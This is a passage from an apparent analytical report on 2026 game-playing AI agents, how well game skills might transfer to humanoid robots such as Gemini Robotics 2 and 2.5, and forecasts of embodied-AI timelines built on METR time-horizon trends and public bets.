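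| Model | Actions | Steps towards a goal | Matching all levels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 79.6% | 91.5% | 80.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 72.7% | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| JARVIS-VLA (game agent) | 28.1% | – | – | – |
| Open-P2P (game agent) | 24.4% | – | – | – |
| NitroGen (game agent) | 22.0% | – | – | – |

Guessing would score 25%, so the three specialised game agents did about as well as chance. They took only the first of the three parts, where Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, scored 62.9%. Fable 5's overall score of 71.2% is an average over all three parts, so it isn't directly comparable with the game agents' scores. Fable 5 ranked only thirteenth among the 44 models that took all three parts.

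Even on the first part, the two kinds of model faced different tests. Fable 5 could read the four options and rule out the implausible ones. The game agents can't answer questions, so they generated actions without seeing the options, and software looked for the closest option. If none was close enough, the answer counted as wrong, so an agent can score below the 25% expected from random guessing. NitroGen also can't read instructions, and the software had to translate its gamepad actions into keyboard and mouse actions.

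The low scores still show a weakness. JARVIS-VLA, an agent trained on Minecraft, scored 54.2% on similar questions drawn from Minecraft recordings like those it had trained on. The question format therefore didn't prevent it from scoring well, and most of the drop to 28.1% was probably because the games were unfamiliar. But three agents can't represent all specialised agents, and the benchmark's list doesn't include Lumine 2, which finished the story of Cyberpunk 2077.

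A high score on these questions also doesn't mean that a model can play. If the frames showed a player ducking behind a wall and reloading, for example, a model could choose "crouch, reload" by recognising those actions and reading the instruction. It wouldn't have to turn the camera by the right amount, press the keys in time, or cope with an enemy who comes round the wall. Only what the recorded player did counts as correct, even where another action would have worked.

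Wang and colleagues measured part of this difference with smaller sets of questions. Given a short instruction, four models correctly identified the player's current action 58.6% of the time on average. An agent playing a game has to choose what to do next, and when the models had to choose the player's future actions, they scored only 34.8%, less than ten points above chance. Telling them the player's longer-term goals raised this to 41.8%.

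The researchers also had 12 models play Minecraft, on 20 tasks with two to six steps each. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 66.1% of the steps and 45% of the tasks. Models that scored higher on the questions generally played better too, so the questions are useful for ranking general-purpose models. However, they are a poor guide to absolute ability, since a model that scored 80.2% on them failed more than half of the tasks.

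### Minecraft from the screen in real time

In the October 2026 run, Gemini agents defeated Minecraft's Ender Dragon by writing programs. In November, *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave four general-purpose agents the same goal, but they saw only screenshots and acted only with a keyboard and mouse. The world kept running while the agents reasoned. They started with nothing and had ten hours, a tight limit given that the Gemini team needed 27.

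Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the four agents, reached 25 of the 76 checkpoints (33%) on the way to the dragon. It averaged 30.3% of the checkpoints when it played eight stages of the journey separately, each with suitable equipment at the start and a two-hour limit. Two of the other agents scored higher on the separate stages than on the whole journey, but none completed a stage.

The researchers then repeated the stages with the world paused during reasoning, and with tools that describe the surroundings in text and carry out actions such as mining a block. The table shows the results for Opus 5.5.

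| Controls | Real time | Paused |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, keyboard and mouse | 30.3% | 38.4% |
| Text descriptions and simple tools | 51.2% | 81.0% |

Removing the time pressure alone added 8 points, and replacing the screen and keyboard alone added 21. Making both changes added 51 points, raising the score from 30% to 81%, and Opus 5.5 completed five of the eight stages. The model evidently has a good deal of knowledge about how to progress in Minecraft, but has trouble reading the picture and controlling the avatar. It made only one attempt at each stage, so chance could explain small differences, but not the 51-point gain.

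Given this result, high scores on GameWorld don't imply similar skill in every kind of game. By late 2026, the best general-purpose models could match practised players in many short browser games but still struggled with a large 3D world that kept moving.

### How these results fit with SIMA 2's

SIMA 2 scored 65%, but the best agent on GameWorld scored 21.2% months later. Both scores can be accurate because the tests measure different things.

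| Test | Play | Typical task | Action training in the tested games | Best score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2's training games | Real time | A short instruction | Yes | 65% | About 71% |
| GameWorld, original test | Paused | A game goal within 100 actions | No specific training | 21.2% | 55.3% and 77.1% |
| PlaySuite | Paused | Make progress in an unfamiliar game | No specific training | 19.5% and 37.0% (partial progress) | None |
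| GameHorizon questions | No play | Pick one of four answers | No specific training for most models | 80.2% | None |
| LiveCraft stages | Real time | Up to two hours of survival | No specific training | 30.3% of checkpoints | None |

The most important difference is probably that SIMA 2 had practised in the games where it scored 65%, whereas the general-purpose models had not practised in the GameWorld and PlaySuite games. Before action training, SIMA 2's base model completed only 3.2% of the automatically scored SIMA tasks, so the low public scores are roughly what one would expect from models of that period.

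Task length also affects success rates. "Open the inventory" is a complete task in SIMA 2's tests, while a GameWorld task may require finishing a level. Because errors compound, an agent as reliable as SIMA 2 would reach about 27% of goals that require three SIMA 2 tasks in a row, which is close to the early GameWorld scores.

The games also require different skills. SIMA 2's commercial games are 3D worlds where a player walks, gathers and builds, so practice in one helps in the others. GameWorld and PlaySuite mix platform games, puzzles, racing and shooting, and in many of their games a badly timed jump brings an immediate penalty.

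Small model size explains only some of the low scores. PlaySuite's models and NitroGen are small, which makes them cheap or fast to run but limits their knowledge and reasoning. However, the large proprietary models tested in GameWorld also scored below 22%, and Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available, did badly in LiveCraft.

Pausing a game helps a slow model, so its score overstates how well it would do in ordinary play. SIMA 2 played without pauses, but short time limits lowered the human scores it is compared with. GameWorld limited people's actions rather than their time, and its two human players' scores differed by 22 points. Claims of "near-human" performance therefore mean little without the test conditions.

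The newer results also qualify the SIMA Team's conclusion that models need separate training to act competently. GPT-6.1 Sol did well on GameWorld without training for those games, especially when it could write its own control programs. The conclusion still looks right for LiveCraft, where agents had to act in a 3D world through a screen and keyboard. Running SIMA 2 on GameWorld and LiveCraft, and GPT-6.1 Sol on the SIMA tasks, would test the conclusion directly. Google DeepMind would have to take part, since it controls SIMA 2 and the SIMA test suite.

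## From virtual worlds to physical robots

Google DeepMind hopes that SIMA 2 will be useful outside games, and the paper *SIMA 2* describes the agent as "a promising path" towards using skills learned in virtual worlds in robots. This can work only if games teach general skills such as navigation, tool use and pursuing goals, these skills carry over to unfamiliar and realistic scenes, and robots can build on them.

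There is good evidence that agents learn general skills from games. SIMA 1 did better when trained on many environments than on one, and SIMA 2 outperformed SIMA 1 in navigation and tool use. The evidence that agents learn to pursue goals is weaker, because a person or Gemini Pro usually chose SIMA 2's next step in longer tasks.

There is only partial evidence that SIMA 2's skills transfer to unfamiliar scenes. The SIMA Team measured success rates in ASKA and Minecraft, but in photorealistic generated scenes it mainly tested whether the agent could walk to an object. Nobody has shown SIMA 2 using a tool in such a scene.

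The SIMA Team hasn't tested whether robots can build on these skills. Every environment in its paper is virtual, and the paper mentions robots only as an eventual application.

"Build on" could also mean two things. Google DeepMind could reuse its method of training a Gemini model further on recorded actions. It already does this with its Gemini Robotics models, which don't depend on SIMA. The second, more interesting claim is that practice in games makes a robot better, so that hours spent chopping trees in Valheim would help it clear a table.

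Julian Togelius was open-minded about SIMA 2's potential for robotics, but told NYU that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games". The university's short notice doesn't include his reasons, though there are plausible ones for both claims.

### What a keyboard leaves out

To pick up a mug in a game, a player walks up to it and presses a key. The game plays an animation and puts the mug in the avatar's hand. A robot has to place its fingers around the mug, grip it firmly enough to hold it without breaking it, and adjust if it starts to slip. One of the hands on Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid has 22 degrees of freedom, meaning 22 independent ways to move. None of the 96 keys SIMA 2 can press controls a finger, and it rarely needs more than a few keys at once.

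A robot also needs information about its own body. *CLIFT* (2026) adapts one of Google DeepMind's smaller robot models to the Unitree G1 humanoid. The model receives two camera images, the positions of the upper-body joints, the torso's tilt and heading, and the body's height. It receives no direct measurement of touch or force, so it has to infer from the images and joint positions whether something is slipping out of the robot's grip.

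Balance may be less of an obstacle to transfer than it seems. The model in *CLIFT* sets target angles for the arm and hand joints, but for the legs it chooses only a walking velocity and a direction to face. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, works out the leg movements and keeps the robot upright, roughly as a game engine does for an avatar. SIMA 2's practice at steering could plausibly help with such a robot. The controller offers no equivalent help with the hands, because the model has to position the fingers itself.

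Timing is also harder when objects can fall. The model in *CLIFT* plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and finishes each plan before making the next, while Lumine chooses new actions every 0.2 seconds. A mug that slips off a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so it could break before the robot's model makes a new plan.

Reinforcement learning is difficult outside a game because failure has far worse consequences. Player-1, the agent that practised in 16 small games, made 51,200 attempts of up to ten seconds each. A robot would need up to 142 hours for the same number of attempts. If someone needed a minute to put everything back after each one, the total would be about 1,000 hours, or six weeks around the clock. During that time, motors and gears would wear out, and the robot might damage itself or its surroundings. Several robots could share the work, but each would need its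 own space and supervision.

A robot can also hurt people. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's planning model for robots can detect people nearby and stop the robot safely if someone comes too close. The company also tests whether the model refuses unsafe actions and asks for help when it is unsure.

Another of its tests uses several hundred harmful requests disguised as normal ones. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of these attacks, up from 82% for the July planning model. The SIMA success rates don't measure anything similar, and an agent that attacks the wrong character in Valheim does no real harm.

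### What may be easier in the real world

The laws of physics are the same in every kitchen, but games can set their own. In Space Engineers, one of SIMA 2's training games, the strength of gravity varies between planets and asteroids. Agents also have to learn each game's controls and menus, some of which, like crafting menus, have no use in physical tasks such as putting a cup on a shelf.

Everyday objects also appear often in the huge set of images used to train a Gemini model. That set probably includes thousands of watering cans, whereas many of the plants and minerals in No Man's Sky exist only in that game.

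Many household tasks also allow more time than the SIMA tests did. Dirty plates, unlike a deer in Valheim, don't move, so a robot can stop to think before picking one up, though the delay might annoy someone waiting for the table.

Developers can also make a robot's job easier in ways that aren't possible in a game. They can add a camera, swap a five-fingered hand for a simple gripper, or ask a factory to deliver parts in the same kind of bin every day. SIMA 2 has to use the same picture and controls as every other player.

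Most of these advantages make it easier to recognise things and decide what to do, while the biggest difficulties arise when the robot touches something. Robots should therefore be better at reaching objects than at handling them. Consistent with this, Artificial Analysis' simulated humanoid was much better at walking than at loading a dishwasher.

### Gemini Robotics 2

On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model that controls a humanoid's whole body. The company's earlier models had controlled only the upper body, for tasks at a table. In one demonstration, a person asked the robot Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin.

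A second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the work, sends instructions to the action model and tracks progress. Parada reports that the two models can complete tasks that take several minutes and hundreds of decisions. Gemini Pro and SIMA 2 divide the work in much the same way.

The table shows success rates from the company's own tests, which Humanoid Guide collected in *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

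| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Pick things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick things up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands (22 degrees of freedom) | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a bin bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
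| Two Franka arms with simple grippers | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
| | Sort various tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | Pick things up and place them | 74.2% |

Games leave out physical details that make some tasks hard for robots. In a game, screwing in a light bulb and unscrewing one would probably both require only holding down a key. The robot, however, succeeded at unscrewing a bulb 92% of the time but at screwing one in only 36% of the time, even though both tasks involve the same objects and similar hand movements. Screwing in is probably harder because the bulb has to meet the thread at the right angle, while a bulb being unscrewed is already aligned.

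The same trained model controlled all three setups, so the better results with grippers don't come from a specialised model. They may come partly from the choice of tasks, since the tests with the Franka arms didn't include tying a bin bag. Humanoid Guide also points out that the release contains no independent test results.

The robots are also slow. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes them pausing over movements that people make without thinking. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said they learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. SIMA 2 has a similar weakness in games.

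### Moving to a new robot

A new robot body is a little like a new game, because familiar tasks require different movements. Google DeepMind measured how well a smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, adapts to robots it had not been trained on. The developers give it a few hours of data from the new robot, typically fewer than 200 examples. The table shows success rates with the smallest and largest amounts of data tested, from the model's documentation, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026).

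| New robot | Previous version | On-Device 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0% → 6.7% | 6.7% → 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% → 33.3% | 24.4% → 75.6% |

With the most data, the new version succeeded more than twice as often as the old one on the Dexmate and eight times as often on the SO101. The number of attempts may have been small, since the SO101 scores would fit, for example, 1 and 8 successes in 15 attempts, but differences of more than 40 percentage points are unlikely to be due to chance.

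This is evidence that experience with some robots helps the model learn to control another, but not that it can control a new robot without examples. SIMA 2 faced that stricter kind of test in ASKA. Google DeepMind also says that On-Device 2 has difficulty with tasks unlike those in its training and with robots that have many joints.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5

On 10 November 2026, Carolina Parada introduced the next version of the main model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Depending on the type of task, its success rate was 30 to 100% higher than an earlier model's, and it worked 20 to 30% faster.

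These are relative gains, so a 100% gain could mean a rise from 40% to 80%, or from 5% to 10%. The Chinese outlet 智东西 gives three individual results in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

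All three gains are better than typical, since the gains for whole types of task reached at most 100%. It is also unclear how much of the progress happened between July and November. Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32% on a dustpan task in July, but the earlier model in this comparison scored zero, so either the two dustpan tests differ a lot or the earlier model was a different one.

Google DeepMind claims "human-level dexterity" on its product page for Gemini Robotics 2.5. The dustpan result makes that hard to accept, because the robot failed to sweep up the rubbish half the time and few adults would. The published results also include no human scores. The SIMA tests are more informative about how agents compare with humans, despite the problems with their time limits.

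The best evidence of practical use comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Gemini Robotics ER tracked the overall work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time.

凤凰网科技 notes that Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed how many attempts the trial included, how long it lasted or how fast the line was moving. The number of attempts matters because 24 successes in 25 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 99%, whereas 960 in 1,000 would give one of about 95% to 97%.

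Readers quoted by 智东西 also pointed out that on an assembly line the remaining 4% matters most. If the 96% refers to single brackets and a container needs ten of them, the robot would fill about two-thirds of the containers without a mistake, and someone would have to find and correct the rest. A factory is also a favourable setting, with known parts and a fixed job, so the result doesn't imply that the robot would do nearly as well in an unfamiliar kitchen.

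### Whether practice in games would help a robot

Google DeepMind's robots improved considerably in 2026, but the published descriptions don't attribute the improvement to games. Parada's announcement of Gemini Robotics 2 mentions neither SIMA nor gameplay. The documentation for On-Device 2 lists its training data as images, text, and robot sensor and action data. Gameplay may have contributed in a way the company hasn't described, but the robots' success rates aren't evidence for SIMA.

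Virtual training more broadly does help robots. The SIMA Team credits physics simulators such as MuJoCo with driving progress in robotics. Developers commonly use such simulators to train walking controllers, because a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage. These simulators calculate the forces on each joint and foot, so the controller practises the same problem it will face on the real machine, whereas Valheim doesn't calculate what an avatar's fingers have to do to hold an axe.

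Models that predict video are a closer parallel to the generated worlds in which SIMA 2 practised. *HuGe* (2026), a paper on training humanoids, describes rapid progress in robot models built on such predictors, mostly for arms fixed in one place. The idea is that a network able to predict how a towel will move when someone pulls a corner has already learned something useful for folding it. But these robot models also learn from demonstrations on real robots. Their success supports using world models as a source of knowledge about physics, which is different from having an agent use a keyboard to practise in a generated world.

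*HuGe* relies mainly on first-person recordings of people, with a smaller amount of robot data to adapt the model to the robot's body. Recordings of people are a serious alternative to gameplay as training material because they show real hands touching real objects, although game recordings are plentiful and include an exact record of every key press.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* scores an older robot model by the share of a task it completed, so the scores aren't comparable with success rates. The model scored 0.83 under conditions like those in its training, 0.81 when the scene looked different, and only 0.54 when the task required different movements. These results suggest that games could help robots cope with new scenery, which they offer a great deal of practice at, although it barely lowered this model's score. Games probably couldn't help with the larger drop, because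 they offer no practice at new hand movements.

Training on games might still improve how a robot searches a building, follows a series of instructions or recovers after a wrong turn. Google DeepMind is unusually well placed to test this because SIMA 2 is a Gemini Flash-Lite model with added gameplay training. The company could train SIMA 2 and the original Flash-Lite on the same robot data, then compare them on the same robot. If SIMA 2 were better at fetching a mug from another room but no better at gripping it, gameplay would have improved its navigation but not its handling of objects. SIMA 2 could also do worse, because habits learned in one setting can hurt performance in another, as Liu and colleagues found with their game-playing agents.

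## What the pace of improvement says about timelines

SIMA 2 appeared 20 months after SIMA 1 and completed about twice as many of the test tasks. Extrapolating that pace gives a date for broadly competent embodied AI, but the date depends heavily on how we define "broadly competent."

### Three levels of competence

| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short instructions in known games | Follow brief instructions as reliably as practised players, in games it has trained on | Gather wood in Valheim |
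| New games | Learn almost any unfamiliar game about as fast as a person does | Start a newly released strategy game after lunch and play it decently by evening |
| Ordinary physical work | Do everyday jobs with a robot body in places it has never seen | Clear up a stranger's kitchen after dinner |

Agents are roughly at human level now on short instructions in known games. SIMA 2 was within 6 points of people in November 2025, although the human time limits make that gap uncertain. For new games, forecasters discuss dates for reaching human level from the end of 2027 to the mid-2030s. The range is widest for ordinary physical work, where rough arithmetic with existing trends gives dates from 2029 to the 2050s.

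A robot that does one fixed job in a factory can be worth its cost long before agents can learn any game, but it would not be broadly competent.

### Extending the line from 31% to 65%

The simplest forecast is that the success rate will keep rising at the same speed. Between March 2024 and November 2025, it rose by 34 percentage points, or 1.7 points a month. At that speed, closing the remaining 6-point gap to the human score of 71% would take about 3.5 months.

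A straight line eventually passes 100%, which no success rate can do. Forecasters often avoid this problem by using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures:

log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

In log-odds, SIMA 1's 31% success rate is −0.80, SIMA 2's 65% is 0.62 and the human 71% is 0.90. The agents gained 1.42 in 20 months, so at that rate the remaining 0.28 would take about 3.9 months. Extrapolating either the log-odds or the raw percentages puts human-level performance in about March 2026.

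Their agreement means little, because two smooth curves through the same points stay close together for a while. Further out they separate.

| Success rate | Straight line | Log-odds line |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| 90% | February 2027 | September 2027 |
| 99% | July 2027 | July 2030 |

The 90% row could also represent human performance, since nobody outside Google DeepMind has a precise figure for how well people do without time limits. If people can complete 90% of the tasks, the forecast date for agents to match them is about a year to a year and a half later.

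Two data points also can't show whether progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down. Much of the improvement may have come from the SIMA Team's one-time switch from a set of small networks to a Gemini model. Newer Gemini models will probably make better agents, but there is no reason to expect each one to add another 34 points.

Only Google DeepMind can check the March 2026 forecast, because its test suite is private. Even if an agent reached 71% that month, it would have matched practised players only at following short instructions in games it knew. The score would not show how well the agent would handle a game it has never seen, or a real kitchen.

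### Task length as a yardstick

Task length has no ceiling, because there is always a longer task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has made a measure based on task length well known in software. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long it can keep running.

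To estimate a horizon, METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on it six times, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

odds of success = e^(β × log₂(h/t))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software tests give an average β of about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task nearly halves the odds. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 35% of two-hour tasks. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about 18 seconds. (METR doesn't report horizons at 99%, because it would need far more very short tasks to measure them.)

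Game agents' progress on task length looks impressive at first. SIMA 1 handled tasks of about ten seconds in March 2024. By November 2025, the first Lumine could finish story chapters that take a person hours, and in December 2026 Lumine 2 finished Cyberpunk 2077, which takes an average player about 27 hours.

Calculating a doubling time from these figures is difficult, partly because Lumine has two obvious results to use, one on the first act of Genshin Impact's story and one on a five-hour chapter of Honkai: Star Rail.

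| Result used for Lumine | Doubling time, 2024 to 2025 | Doubling time, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First act of Genshin Impact, 78 minutes for new players | 2.3 months | 2.9 months |
| Chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, about 5 hours | 1.8 months | 5.1 months |

Progress looks almost steady with the first choice but seems to slow sharply in 2026 with the second, even though the agents are the same in both rows.

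These results cannot form a proper trend because they measure different things. SIMA 1's ten seconds is the usual length of the tasks its developers gave it. Lumine completed 14 of 15 attempts at parts of a mission, and Lumine 2 completed a playthrough but has no published success rate. None of these is a 50% horizon, and the agents come from different groups and played different games.

A long game isn't necessarily a long task in METR's sense. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Cyberpunk 2077 falls somewhere in between, because its missions depend on one another but a player following quest markers can forget most of the first ten hours and still finish.

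METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports a similar problem with video, where length was a poor guide to difficulty. One Gemini model correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. The longer videos were at least 15 times as long but only somewhat harder, so METR left video out of its main comparison. Hours of play may also be a poor guide to difficulty in games where the later hours are much like the earlier ones.

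A time horizon calculated from SIMA scores is close to meaningless. For tests that report only an overall score, METR's shortcut is to assume that β is 0.6 and solve for the horizon. If a typical SIMA task takes a person ten seconds, this gives a horizon of 4 seconds for SIMA 1 and 20 seconds for SIMA 2, which implies a doubling time of 8.5 months. But the same formula gives human players a horizon of 28 seconds, and people can plainly play games for longer than that. They failed SIMA tasks because of short time limits and wandering attention, and such failures don't compound over a longer session.

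### Software, driving and robots

METR's data on software are much better. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. That figure refers to what a skilled professional could get done on a single problem in that time, so it has little in common with the result for Cyberpunk 2077, which happens to take about as long.

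ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested the doubling time by reanalysing the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by more than a factor of two in either direction.

But equal multiples of task length don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If difficulty in games is similarly flat over some range of task lengths, an agent could improve quickly within that range and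 then slow down, and a forecast based only on the fast period would greatly overestimate later progress.

It is unclear whether games and robots will follow the software trend. METR found in 2025 that horizons in mathematics, science questions and programming were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages, the closest task in the study to playing a game, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks occurred in more than three-quarters of 550 failures examined on OSWorld, a computer-use test. Game agents have had similar trouble aiming, so a two-year lag is a reasonable first guess for them.

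Progress in driving was far slower. METR estimated how long Tesla's self-driving software could go before a driver had to take over, and found that this doubled about every 20 months. The data came from owners' reports and tracking apps, and METR thought Waymo was probably well ahead of Tesla. The study also included RLBench, a set of robot-arm tasks, but METR gave no doubling time for it in its findings and had yet to test whether longer RLBench tasks are harder for AI.

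The choice between these trends greatly changes the timeline for physical work. The table assumes that a general household robot in December 2026 can do half of the jobs that take a person one minute, and that the goal is to do jobs that take an eight-hour day. It uses METR's formula with a β of 0.6.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Eight-hour jobs, 50% success | Eight-hour jobs, 99% success |
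|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Software, 2026 report | 2029 | 2031 |
| 7 months | Software, long-run average in METR's first study | 2032 | 2036 |
| 20 months | Tesla driving, 2025 study | 2041 | 2054 |

These dates show the likely sources of disagreement about robots, but they aren't predictions, because the starting point is invented and β comes from software. Starting from ten-minute jobs instead of one-minute jobs would make the dates one year earlier on the fastest trend and five and a half years earlier on the slowest. Switching from the fastest trend to the slowest delays them by 12 years at 50% success and by more than 20 at 99%.

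### Forecasts about new games

Forecasters and critics have written down fairly precise criteria for whether AI can play new games. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* includes one in a December 2024 bet between Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The blogger Scott Alexander put a similar question, *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games*, to a prediction market. Another market question, *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game*, uses a criterion from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Julian Togelius and colleagues proposed a fourth test, described in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*.

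| Proposed by | Games | Time to learn | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Brundage | Almost any new game | Minutes or hours | Master the basics and solve original puzzles |
| Alexander | Random games, with success in over half | No practice beforehand | Match an amateur who hasn't practised either, and improve at a rate not too far below the amateur's |
| Cotra | A new type of game | One hour | Human level |
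| Togelius and colleagues | The 100 top games on Steam or the iOS App Store | About as long as a person needs | Win |

Alexander's criterion is the most lenient. The AI only has to play as well as a beginner, who may play very badly. It is also allowed to improve about ten times more slowly, so if a person learns to play a game within three tasks, the AI gets about 30. SIMA 2 might match a beginner in some games, but it would fail the requirement to improve because it doesn't learn while it plays. An agent that keeps written notes, as the Gemini agents in Minecraft did, has a better chance.

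Cotra offered the one-hour criterion as a demonstration that might change someone's mind about timelines. Traders gave it a 39% chance in April 2025. SIMA 2, released that November, wouldn't have qualified for the same reason.

Togelius's test is the hardest, and broad training makes it harder to run. Lumine 2 trained on 134 games, so a fair test would have to exclude any of those from the list of 100. It made hours of progress in the 14 unfamiliar games in its evaluation, which is encouraging but well short of winning.

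The bet sits in the middle, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. GPT-6.1 Sol beat a practised person's success rate in short browser games when the games paused for it, so it can apparently master the basics of many small games. But Claude Opus 5.5 reached less than a third of the checkpoints in Minecraft, a well-known game, when it had to use the screen, keyboard and mouse in real time. The bet's "almost any" wording also sets a demanding standard. However, a year remains, and the rules allow around a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, enough for a good deal of game-specific engineering.

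Brundage wins the bet if AI can do eight of its ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks also include writing books of Pulitzer quality and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, so an agent that learned every new game wouldn't settle the bet. Brundage staked $20,000 against $2,000, a fair wager only for someone at least 91% confident of winning. In January 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave him a 17% chance (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). Only 54 people had taken part, though, and the forecast predates every agent described here except SIMA 1.

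Forecasts for individual games show how much "a new game" can cover. In November 2025, the estimates listed alongside Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) were as follows:

| Achievement | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Learn Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari platform game, in under 30 minutes | April 2026 |
| Win Portal 2, a 3D puzzle game, on the first run | May 2029 |
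| Reach the main ending of The Talos Principle, another 3D puzzle game, without being told to | July 2036 |

The first and last forecasts are ten years apart. Seven people made the Talos forecast, which ranged from 2032 to past the end of 2039. It is probably too late, given what agents have done since. The ordering still makes sense, because The Talos Principle requires the agent to work out the goal without a quest marker.

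None of these questions involves a robot.

### Reasons to expect early dates

The SIMA Team's argument for optimism is that an embodied agent can benefit from progress made elsewhere. When Gemini Pro directs SIMA 2, the team can swap in a newer Gemini model and, as it writes in *SIMA 2*, "immediately take advantage of the latest reasoning capabilities". The rise in GameWorld scores from 21% to 84% within about seven months fits this argument well, since the newer model was not specially trained on those games.

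But better reasoning doesn't automatically produce better play. When Xie and colleagues gave four general-purpose agents only screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse, none solved any of the 29 Minecraft tasks. Ready-made tools for complicated actions raised Opus 5.5's average on the stages from 30.3 to 98.9 in real time, and the model killed the Ender Dragon in one run with such tools. Its main weakness was again in seeing and moving.

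That may be the best reason to expect rapid progress in new games, even though it seems to weaken the SIMA Team's argument. Zou reports that low-level control is no longer the main bottleneck for Lumine 2, a small model that learned from about 10,000 hours of play. Faisal reports that training it took 256 graphics processors, a modest number for a large AI laboratory. One system has the knowledge and planning, another has the perception and motor control, and nothing obvious prevents a developer from training the first on the second's data. The Lumine 2 team has released its data, training recipe and model for anyone to use.

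Self-generated practice could remove the need for most human recordings. The SIMA Team writes that its agent "could continue to invent and learn new tasks endlessly", and sees better world models and better agents improving each other. So far, the published gains are on tasks the agent had practised or very similar ones. Practice is also slow by human standards. Player-1's 51,200 attempts amount to as much as nine hours in each of its 16 small games, while most people would pick up a simple shooting game in a few minutes.

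In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports having predicted in January that the longest software horizon would rise from five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, though the estimate was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra decided that the January forecast was much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours comes from different tasks, but it suggests that the forecast was not far off, and Cotra had allowed for a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Software progress in 2026 was very fast, and a forecaster who trusted the faster version of the trend would have done well.

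In 2025, METR extended this reasoning to fields where AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes, arguing that horizons there might grow to days or weeks within five years. It acknowledged that computer use was the only such field for which it had good evidence, so it couldn't tell whether these fields usually catch up or stagnate.

### Reasons to expect later dates

Togelius and colleagues think software is a misleading guide. According to NYU Tandon's summary, they describe coding as a kind of game with clear rules, definite goals and immediate feedback, on which developers have trained their models extensively. A model that has mastered coding may still be poor at other games.

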